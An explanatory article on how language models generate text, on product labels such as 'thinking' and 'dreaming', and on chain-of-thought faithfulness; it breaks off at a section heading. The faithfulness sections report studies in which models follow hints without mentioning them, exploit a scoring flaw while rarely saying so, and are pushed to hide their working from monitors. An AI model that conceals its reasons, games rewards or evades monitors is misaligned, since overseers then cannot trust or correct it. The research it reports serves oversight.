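# Human terms for language models: what companies and the press say, and what the models compute

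## How a language model turns a prompt into text

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the program again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an answer to a question. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce their text this way, and so do the systems that now write software or work on mathematical proofs for days at a time.

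Company announcements and news reports mostly describe models in human terms, saying that they think, reason and plan, or that they apologise, blackmail people and go rogue. The usual name for this is anthropomorphic wording, which means describing a system in words ordinarily used for human minds, feelings or conduct. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, who work for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, quote headlines such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself" in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026). They argue that all such language misleads, because a model only calculates which next word is plausible. Other writers answer that "it only predicts the next word" is misleading too. The dispute is partly about how the computation works and partly about what a word like "think" implies.

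### Tokens, layers and scores

A model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first turns the text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments such as "ing", punctuation marks and even the spaces between words (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026). All tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and each entry has a number. The model receives the text as a list of these numbers.

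Each token's number picks out one row of a large table. The row is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, that represents the token. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" as in "savings bank". The layers of the network then change it. In each layer, the model compares the vector at each position with the vectors at earlier positions, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and adds a mixture of the earlier vectors in those proportions. Engineers call this step attention. Another calculation then transforms each vector separately before the next layer. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" differs between the two phrases. After dozens of layers, the vector at the last position contains the information the model has gathered from the whole text to predict what comes next. Vaswani and colleagues introduced this design, the transformer, in 2017.

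The model multiplies the last vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be any size, positive or negative, and are not yet probabilities.

### From scores to one token

Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens. For the text "The cat slept on the", suppose the scores come out as 2 for "sofa", 1 for "bed" and 0 for "roof". A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

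pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum below the line runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the result. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "sofa" gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. Other temperatures give other splits from the same scores:

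| Temperature | "sofa" (score 2) | "bed" (score 1) | "roof" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Adding ten to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because only the gaps between scores matter. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every gap. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so no temperature can make "roof" the most likely. The full list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution.

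The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which engineers call sampling. At T = 1, it generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.665, it outputs "sofa"; if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, "bed"; and if it is higher, "roof". Some systems shorten the list first. A setting called top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. In this example, setting top-p to 0.9 removes "roof" and gives "sofa" a 73% chance and "bed" 27%.

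In the example at T = 1, one run in three produces a token other than the most likely one. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's statement that models "merely produce the most likely outputs" is therefore slightly inaccurate at this step.

The software appends the drawn token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. If the drawn token was "roof", every later token depends on text that puts the cat on a roof. The loop ends when the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer, or when the text reaches a length limit. As *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* points out, multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole string. If the most likely token has a 90% chance at each of 100 steps, the chance of drawing it every time is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. Two people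 who ask the same question therefore rarely get the same wording, even when nearly every step is close to certain.

### Fixed parameters and changing context

The numbers in the table and the multipliers in the layers are the model's parameters, or weights. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) puts their number in the hundreds of billions. Their values are set by a training program, which gives the model a stretch of text as input, mostly from the internet, and checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next in the original. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example at T = 1, the loss would be 0.41 if the original text continued with "sofa" and 2.41 if it continued with "roof". An algorithm then calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves them all slightly in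 those directions. These steps are repeated over an enormous quantity of text.

The parameters stop changing when training ends. What users type doesn't alter them, and everyone using a given version of a model uses the same ones. Answers vary because the random draw and the context vary. The context is all the text the model receives at a given moment, including instructions from the company that runs the product, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own earlier output.

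This is why the word "remember" needs care. A model's output can refer back to the first message in a conversation because the software includes that message again in the input for each new reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* addresses developers who assemble this message history themselves. The two models have a default context limit of a million tokens. When a developer moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.2 to the older Claude Opus 5.5, the text of the conversation carries over, but Anthropic's software removes the intermediate text that Fable generated before its answers. Like anything else the software leaves out of the context, that text plays no part in Opus's next reply.

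Memory across conversations usually works along the same lines. Software saves a note, such as "the user is vegetarian", or keeps old chats in a searchable store. When the user later asks for a recipe, the software places the note in the context before the question, and the model produces a recipe without meat. "The assistant remembered that she is vegetarian" is a fair report of what the customer experienced, but it is more exact to say that the application retrieved a saved note and added it to the prompt. The difference matters in practice because a user can ask the company to delete the note, and a mistaken note will distort answers until somebody removes it. A company may also train a later model on old conversations. This does change parameters, but only in a new version that all its customers share.

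### Why answers differ even at temperature zero

The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0. When T is set to zero, software by convention skips the random draw and always picks the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. With fixed parameters, the same context and no random draw, the model should produce the same text every time.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different texts for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the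 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store each of these numbers with a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250, because 1253.4 does not fit. The order of addition can therefore change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracting the large number gives 0, while subtracting the large number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and changing the order can shift the last digits of a score.

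Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to how busy the server is. To save money, a server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. Other customers' requests can therefore change the last digits of the scores. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a tiny change can swap them. The two runs then have different contexts and go on to produce different text. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips, whose thousands of parallel units can finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab ran the same large matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a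 smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of the lab's two rewritten versions.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports that the number and type of chips, as well as the batch size, can change responses significantly, especially in models that write long intermediate text, because an early rounding difference can grow over many tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built the Thinking Machines method into it. Repeatable output is therefore possible for those who run their own servers and accept slower output, but customers of the large companies generally have no assurance of it. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a "seed", a number that fixes the random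 draw, but warns that even with a seed "deterministic output isn't guaranteed".

Many of those customers can no longer set the temperature. Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and some values cause an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting when the model will write intermediate text before its answer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always write such text, so developers can't set a temperature for them; GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can answer without it. Google has ignored the setting for Gemini 3.6 Flash since that model's general release on July 21, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). It plans to return an error for the setting in later generations, and it advises developers who want more consistent output to write more explicit instructions.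 The tip to "set the temperature to zero" now applies mainly to older models, some of the smaller ones, and open models that people run themselves. Anyone who reports what a large commercial model "said" is usually reporting one draw, made at a setting the company chose.

### Post-training, agents and the character

After its first stage of training, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Companies then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Engineers train it on sample conversations in which questions get answers. People compare pairs of replies, and training raises the probability of the kind they prefer; Williams and Tobin-Miyaji mention the "friendly, reassuring, and knowledgeable tone" that results. For mathematics and programming, where a computer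 can check the result, training raises the probability of whatever token sequences led to a correct proof or a working program.

After post-training, a model still computes a next-token distribution and software still draws from it, but the probabilities come from a different source. Before post-training, a probability of 66% for "sofa" is an estimate of how often such a text continues with "sofa". Afterwards, it also reflects which outputs earned a reward. The description of a model as a device for finding the "most statistically plausible" next word fits a model well before post-training, but it fits a finished product less well, where a token can have a high probability because it led to programs that ran during training.

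Chat products only output text, but many current systems also search the web, edit files and send messages. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, defines such systems briefly: "agent = model + harness". The harness is ordinary software around the model that lists the available tools in the model's context. When the model outputs a request in the right format, such as one to run a test or delete a file, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. OpenAI tells developers, "Your application still executes the tool and manages pending work." When someone says "the AI deleted the database", a model output a deletion command, and software executed it with permission that people had given it.

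The harness can matter as much as the model. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford University, helped to build several harnesses for research mathematics and compares each with a model used without a harness. GPT-6 Astra, even with guidance from an expert, failed to produce a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry called the Hartshorne conjecture. The same model inside a harness named Pharos produced one in 20 hours without human help. These are selected cases and Liu is describing his own systems, so they do not show how much a harness helps on average, but they do show that what a system can do depends on more than the model's parameters. A simpler harness, Rethlas, has one part that writes a proof and another that checks it, in a loop. Liu says that it mimics "one mathematician and a referee", a rather informative human term for this arrangement of prompts.

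Post-training and instructions also give the output a consistent speaker, here called the character. Claude and ChatGPT have names, manners and a habit of writing "I". The character is a pattern in the text, and developers can adjust it by adding text. OpenAI offers advice on "personality and writing style", and Google advertises better "persona consistency" in one of its smaller models. The character is roughly comparable to a novel's narrator. When a narrator says "I was afraid", the reader learns something about the narrator but can't tell whether the novelist was afraid. Similarly, "I am happy to help" is the character's line, and it doesn't show whether anything in the computation corresponds to happiness. The comparison is imperfect because a novelist has a life apart from the book, and nobody has shown that a model has anything of the kind.

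### What "it predicts the next word" leaves open

The phrase "next-word predictor" accurately describes a language model's output step and the first stage of its training, where the loss depends only on the next token. Calling a model "just a next-word predictor" is more questionable, because "just" adds a claim about the layers between the input and the output.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog essay of February 2026, argues that calling a language model just a next-token predictor confuses what it was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training selects parameters that predict tokens well, whatever method they use. The essay cites Anthropic's research into how Claude predicts a line break in text with lines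 of even width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already holds and compare that with the usual width. The researchers found that it represents the count as a position along a coiled curve in six-dimensional space, and makes the comparison by an operation that amounts to rotating the curve. Predicting the line break is next-token prediction in the strictest sense, and it involves something very like counting and comparing, which nobody programmed.

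The example shows that a model does more than look up which token tends to follow the last one. It gives less support to the essay's larger claim that, at a middle level, the processes in people and in models both look like "good, normal thinking", because a thermostat also compares two quantities. Only studies of particular tasks can show how much of what a model does resembles human thought, and the line-break study covers a small task.

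A mathematical result helps to explain why such machinery arises. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a model is trained to predict single tokens well enough, its output cannot be told apart from real text even over longer stretches, such as a paragraph. If a test could tell the two apart, one could use it to improve the model's predictions and lower its loss, so no such test exists for a model with the lowest attainable loss. Training a model to predict one token at a time thus also trains it to get whole passages right, including whatever keeps a story or a proof consistent from beginning to end. The standard of comparison is the training text, errors included, so the theorem does not guarantee that the output is true. It also does not explain how the layers achieve the match, because it concerns only the output.

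*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that a language model can also be described in higher-level terms, such as question answerer or trip planner. If the lowest-level description were the only correct one, the model would be "just a number cruncher", since its computation is all arithmetic. Most people feel that this goes too far. The paper argues that "next-token predictor" is also correct because training rewards and penalises the system for its tokens. Similar reasons support the higher-level descriptions, and post-training strengthens the argument because it rewards whole answers. The paper adds that the choice of description matters in practice, because people hold an adviser to different standards than a word predictor. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji would object that calling the model an adviser is dangerous because it draws attention away from the company that built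 the product. Their objection concerns the effects of a description, which need separate evidence from its accuracy.

### Two senses of a mental word

Much of the disagreement over human terms arises because people can use the same word to make two different claims. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra "likes to ask non-blocking questions as it's working". In the functional sense, a mental word means only that a system does a certain job or shows a certain pattern. "Likes to ask" then means that the output often contains such questions unless the prompt discourages them, which a developer can check by counting. In the experiential sense, the word means that there is something it is like for the system to be in that state, a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in a 1974 essay. "Likes" would then mean that asking is pleasant for the model, which a developer could not establish by counting questions.

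Mental words differ in how much they describe function and how much they describe experience. "Plan" is largely functional, since a system plans if it settles on an end point and works towards it, while "suffer" is almost wholly experiential. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji write that generative AI cannot "feel, understand, or intend anything", which denies three different abilities at once. A model might lack all feeling and still meet a functional test for understanding a question, such as answering new variants of it correctly. Similarly, finding that a model computes an end point in advance is evidence that it plans in the functional sense, but not evidence that it experiences anything.

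The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known defence of the functional use. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), and later in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do, with a chess computer as his main example. One can predict its moves from the physics of its circuits, which is exact but hopelessly slow, or from its design, if one knows the program. One can also treat it as a player that knows the rules, believes its queen is under threat and aims to win, and work out what such a player would do. This third method, predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and aims, is the intentional stance. It is the only method a human opponent can use in time against a good chess program. Dennett held that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail.

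The intentional stance often works for language models. We can predict a coding agent's next ten actions better by assuming that it is trying to make the tests pass than by studying its billions of parameters. But no belief or aim explains why 8 answers in 1,000 placed Feynman's birth in "New York City" and the others in "Queens". The two options had nearly equal scores, and rounding errors that varied with the server's load changed which one came out ahead.

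Critics of Dennett object that good predictions are too weak a test. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass for an intelligent speaker, and the intentional stance would predict its behaviour well, yet it would only look up entries in a table. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Dennett replied that no such table could exist, because it would have to be larger than the universe. The arithmetic supports him on that narrow point, and it applies to language models too. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens has more than 5,000 digits, while the number of parameters in the model that wrote about Feynman, 235 billion, has twelve. The model therefore cannot be looking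 up a stored reply when the context is new.

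## "Thinking": the text a model produces before its answer

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, the first in a series of models "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". The company wrote that it had trained them to think problems through "much like a person would", and that they learn to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, a model from the series solved 83% of the problems, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o solved 13%.

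Customers noticed a pause before o1 answered. During it, the model generated text that OpenAI did not show them, and ChatGPT displayed a short summary under a label such as "Thought for 12 seconds". On the day of the release, Willison (2024) drew attention in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* to these hidden tokens, which developers paid for but could not read. Researchers call such text a chain of thought. "Intermediate text" is a plainer name, because it describes only where the text appears.

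The word "thinking" suggests that this text helps the model reach better answers, and that reading it shows how the model reached them. These claims need separate tests, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

### The labels in current products

All three of the largest companies now use the word "thinking". OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* tells users they can choose "how much ChatGPT thinks". The settings run from Instant to Extra High, and OpenAI describes Medium as "Standard thinking" and High as "Extended thinking". Customers on the free plan can select "Think" for harder questions. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI called the visible record a "Thinking trace".

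Claude displays a "Thinking" indicator with a timer, and users can open a section above the answer to see the "thought process". The timer shows "how long Claude has been processing", according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, which is a more careful phrase than "Thinking". Users can't switch the feature off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic advises those who want to "make Claude think less" to choose a lower effort level.

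Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a "thinking process" in which Gemini "reasons internally before responding". Developers can request "thought summaries", and Google charges for "thought tokens". Google calls the full text the model's "raw thoughts" elsewhere in its documentation.

Customers of these products do not get the full text. Developers who use Claude receive at most a summary written by a different model, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. On the newest models, they receive the summary only if they ask for it. Anthropic still charges for all the tokens in the original text. It says it summarises the text to prevent misuse, and in 2024 OpenAI named competitive advantage among its reasons for withholding the full text. In a sample record from Google's documentation, for a small logic puzzle about who lives in which house, the model generated 171 tokens of answer and 297 tokens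 of hidden intermediate text, nearly two thirds of its output.

The timer measures elapsed time, which is a poor guide to the amount of work. In 12 seconds, a server that generates 100 tokens a second produces 1,200 tokens of intermediate text, while a busier one that generates 50 a second produces only 600. Even the number of tokens is a poor measure of how hard a problem was, since a model can repeat the same steps many times without making progress.

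### How training produces the text

A language model can produce step-by-step text without special training, because the internet text it learned from contains many worked solutions. Companies make this step-by-step text more useful with reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. The large American companies publish few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in January 2025, when it released its R1 model.

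The training program gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, and the model produces a group of attempts, each consisting of intermediate text and a final answer. A checking program then gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also gave a small reward for the correct format.) The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

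Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and sd(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters to make every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores. It repeats this for many thousands of problems.

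Training gives the intermediate tokens the same score as the answer they lead to, without checking whether they form a sound argument. If an attempt contains a false step and still ends in the right answer, training makes the false step more probable too. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that this procedure comes "with no guarantees of trace correctness".

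The method still works very well. DeepSeek first used it to train R1-Zero, without any human-written examples of reasoning. During training, the model's score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its intermediate text grew from a few hundred tokens to several thousand, although no reward depended on length. The text also mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, with additional data and a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. R1's text looks like someone thinking aloud in fluent English partly because DeepSeek trained it to be readable.

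### Why more text gives better answers

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model with 80 layers, for example, passes the text so far through all 80 before producing the next token, whether that token ends a greeting or gives the answer to a long calculation. A model that must answer immediately has to fit the whole calculation into those layers. If it can produce other tokens first, they join the context and serve as working storage.

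Anthropic's documentation has a convenient example, the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of Claude's intermediate text contains three lines:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

This is Euclid's algorithm, in which each line divides the previous divisor by the previous remainder until nothing is left over. The answer is the last remainder above zero, 21. The second line needs 147, the remainder from the first line. Once 147 is in the context, the attention step can read it from there, and the model doesn't have to recompute it. Anthropic uses the term "scratch work" for what a model lacks when it answers in a single pass, and the term describes this use of the text rather well.

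There is a mathematical reason to expect that writing text before answering helps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that an idealised transformer that must answer at once can solve only a limited class of problems, roughly those that a computer can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps. If the transformer can first write a number of tokens that grows as a power of the input's length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way. The proof shows what such a network could do with suitable parameters, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

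OpenAI's comparison of 83% with 13% doesn't isolate the effect of intermediate text, because the two models were also trained differently. In 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google tested the effect in a single model, PaLM, without changing its parameters. Each prompt contained eight sample problems followed by a new school-level word problem. PaLM solved 17.9% of the new problems when the samples showed only the answers, and 56.9% when they also showed the steps, which led it to write steps of its own. Companies later let users turn this kind of intermediate text on or off. Anthropic introduced such a setting, "extended thinking", with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and said that it gives "the very same model" more time.

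### Text that helps without making sense

Producing text before an answer can improve a model's accuracy even if the model does not use the text as a person uses notes. In 2024 Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on two artificial problems, replacing the intermediate steps with rows of dots. These models were still much more accurate than models that had to answer immediately. The dots stored no results, but each gave the model another position at which to compute. The models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training data.

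Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University ran a more direct test with mazes. A standard search program called A* finds the shortest path through a maze and can log every square it considers. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to output such a log and then the path. Because A* follows strict rules, a program could check whether each log was a valid search of the maze. The models often produced a correct path after an invalid log. The researchers then trained other models on logs from different mazes, so the intermediate text was unrelated to the problem. These models found correct paths about as often as those trained on the proper logs, and did better in some tests on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

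In a related study from the same group, Bhambri and colleagues trained models on several kinds of intermediate text and asked 100 people how easy each kind was to follow. Training on text from DeepSeek's R1 produced the most accurate models, but people found that text the hardest to follow.

The maze result shows that intermediate text can improve answers even if its content is irrelevant, but the content may still matter in a large commercial model. The maze models were not trained on ordinary language, whereas Claude and ChatGPT learned from billions of documents in which the steps of an argument usually bear on its conclusion. In the common divisor example, a model that wrote 146 instead of 147 would probably get the wrong answer. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) credits the human analogy with inspiring step-by-step prompting,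 but argues that it has kept researchers from trying other designs. In one such design, the model uses its last vector directly as the next input, without converting it into a token.

### Whether the text shows how the model reached its answer

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how closely a model's account of its working matches what determined its output. They can't directly compare the text with the computation, which consists of billions of multiplications, so most tests change something in the prompt or the text and see how the answer changes.

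Later work followed two studies from 2023, which *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's sample questions so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often for new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons. Lanham and colleagues edited the intermediate text, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. On some tasks the final answer usually changed, which suggests that the model had used the text. On other tasks the answer rarely changed.

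The best-known experiment is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint about the answer and once with one. They used six kinds of hint. One was a user's remark that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. Another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer found there. The researchers then selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, and counted how often the intermediate text mentioned using the hint.

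Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. The text that left out the hint was on average longer than the text that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings its text mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

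The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports tests with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and produced a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must have justified an answer that the model would have given anyway. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small model without trained intermediate text, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. Models omit the influence of a hint far more often than they contradict themselves in this way.

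Kambhampati and colleagues find such results unsurprising, because training rewards the answer and not the text before it. Their main example is the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's paper, where R1-Zero's text breaks off and a statement of sudden insight follows. A person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has already happened. They argue that a model has no such internal state, and that its next step differs from the previous one only because the context contains one more token.

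This describes the input correctly but overstates the point about the model's state. The attention step also draws on the vectors from earlier positions, which contain much information that the words do not show. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek R1 and an open OpenAI model using probes, small programs trained to predict a model's answer from its vectors. "Aha" and similar turns occurred almost only in texts where the probes' predicted answer shifted substantially. The word often accompanied a real change in the computation, though nothing in the result suggests that the model experienced an insight.

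The same study found that on easy factual questions, the probes could predict the final answer very early, while the model kept generating text that compared the options as if the answer were still undecided. Stopping at that point saved up to 80% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, stopping early saved only about 30%, because the answer formed as the model generated the text.

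### When the model cannot do without the text

The main reply to the sceptics rests on that difference between easy and hard questions. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes intermediate text that rationalises an answer from text that the model needs to compute it. A hint such as "the professor thinks it's A" requires no working, so the model can follow it without mentioning it in the text. If the model needs several steps to use a hint, it has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place.

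Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the hints, and this time the intermediate text showed what the model was doing. They also tried to make models hide their working from a monitor, a second program that checks the text for signs of misconduct. This worked only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against that particular monitor. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, reached a similar conclusion the same year. When a clue was too complicated to use without writing something down, the text nearly always showed that the model had used it.

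The argument is convincing because it follows from how the text works as storage. But it applies only to tasks that are hard for the model concerned, and a stronger model can do more without writing anything down. It also doesn't guarantee that the stored information will be readable. R1-Zero's mixture of languages arose without any attempt to hide anything, and a company that trained only for correct answers might end up with text that no reader could follow.

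The newest hint experiments find higher rates of acknowledgement than Anthropic did, and large differences between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The share of cases in which the text acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. The rate also depends on how acknowledgements are detected. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three detection methods to the same texts and obtained 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

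*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the intermediate text with the answer that follows. In 55.4% of about 10,500 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in the intermediate text but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. Keywords are only a rough measure, since a text can mention a hint and dismiss it. Still, a user who saw only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

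Researchers can run these tests on open models because they can read the full text. They can't do the same with Claude Fable 5.2 because, according to Anthropic's documentation, "no display setting returns the raw chain of thought". Anthropic still tells users that reviewing the "Thinking" section can be valuable for "verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". That section shows another model's summary of the chain of thought, which may itself omit what decided the answer. The summary can help users spot a misread question or a wrong figure, but they have to check the answer itself to verify it.

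### "Dreaming"

Anthropic introduced a second name of this kind, "dreaming", on May 6, 2026, at a developer conference in San Francisco. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reported that agents would now be able to "dream" and remember past work. The feature is part of Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for other companies. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) defines dreaming as "a scheduled process" that reviews past sessions and "curates memories so agents improve over time".

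An agent saves notes in a collection of text called a memory store, and after many sessions the notes contain duplicates and contradictions. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains how a developer can have a model tidy them. The developer selects the model, a memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, and can add an instruction such as "focus on coding-style preferences". The model reads these and writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding patterns it finds across the transcripts. If two old notes give different file formats for a client's reports, the new store should keep the current one. The job takes a few minutes to a few hours, and Anthropic charges by the token.

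The developer can read the result, then use or delete it. According to the guide, the process never alters the original store, but Anthropic's programming reference lists a setting that writes the result to the existing store. In the agents Anthropic calls "self-improving", the notes improve while the model's parameters stay the same. Anthropic reports that with this process, the completion rate of agents at the legal software company Harvey rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests, but gives neither the starting rate nor the number of tasks.

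*I Am Begging AI Companies to Stop Naming Features After Human Processes*, published in *Wired* on the day of the launch, called for an end to product names that "rip off human cognitive processes", including "thinking" and "memory". The writer worries that such names lead people to trust the tools too much and to see qualities in them that are not there.

The objection is stronger against "dreaming" than against "thinking". "Thinking" can mean doing intermediate work that improves an answer, and the experiments with and without intermediate text support that use. "Dreaming" is mostly a word for an experience. Anthropic's analogy presumably rests on the theory that sleep helps people consolidate memories, but a person can't inspect the result of a night's sleep and discard it, and dreams are not usually associated with organizing records. "Memory review" would have been a clearer name for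 customers. An earlier version of the guide invited developers to let Claude "reflect on past sessions", and Anthropic has since changed "reflect on" to "review".

### More exact wording

Button labels have to be short, so "thinking" will probably stay in menus. News reports and product descriptions have room for a full sentence, and the following versions describe only what the software does.

| Label | More exact sentence |
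|---|---|
| Models that "spend more time thinking before they respond" (o1) | OpenAI trained these models to produce intermediate text first, which makes a correct answer more likely. |
| "Thinking", with a running timer (Claude) | The model has been processing the request for 12 seconds and has not started its answer. |
| "Thought for 12 seconds" (ChatGPT) | The answer began after 12 seconds, during which the model produced intermediate text. |
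| "Extended thinking" or a high "thinking level" | At this setting the model usually produces more intermediate text, which takes longer and uses more tokens. |
| "Thought process" (Claude) | Another model wrote this summary of the intermediate text, which may omit what decided the answer. |
| "Raw thoughts" (Gemini) | This is the full intermediate text, before Google summarises it. |
| "Dreaming" (Claude Managed Agents) | A model is reading transcripts of the agent's past sessions and rewriting its saved notes. |

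## "Reasoning": a puzzle study and the dispute over it

The "reasoning models" that companies sell write intermediate text before answering. In June 2025, six researchers at Apple tested such models on puzzles of increasing size to find where their reasoning fails. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that above a certain puzzle size, the models almost never produced a correct solution. Some news sites took this to mean that the models could not reason at all. In September 2026, OpenAI published its models' solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and one of its executives said that any definition of "think" that excluded such systems was wrong.

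### Apple's four puzzles

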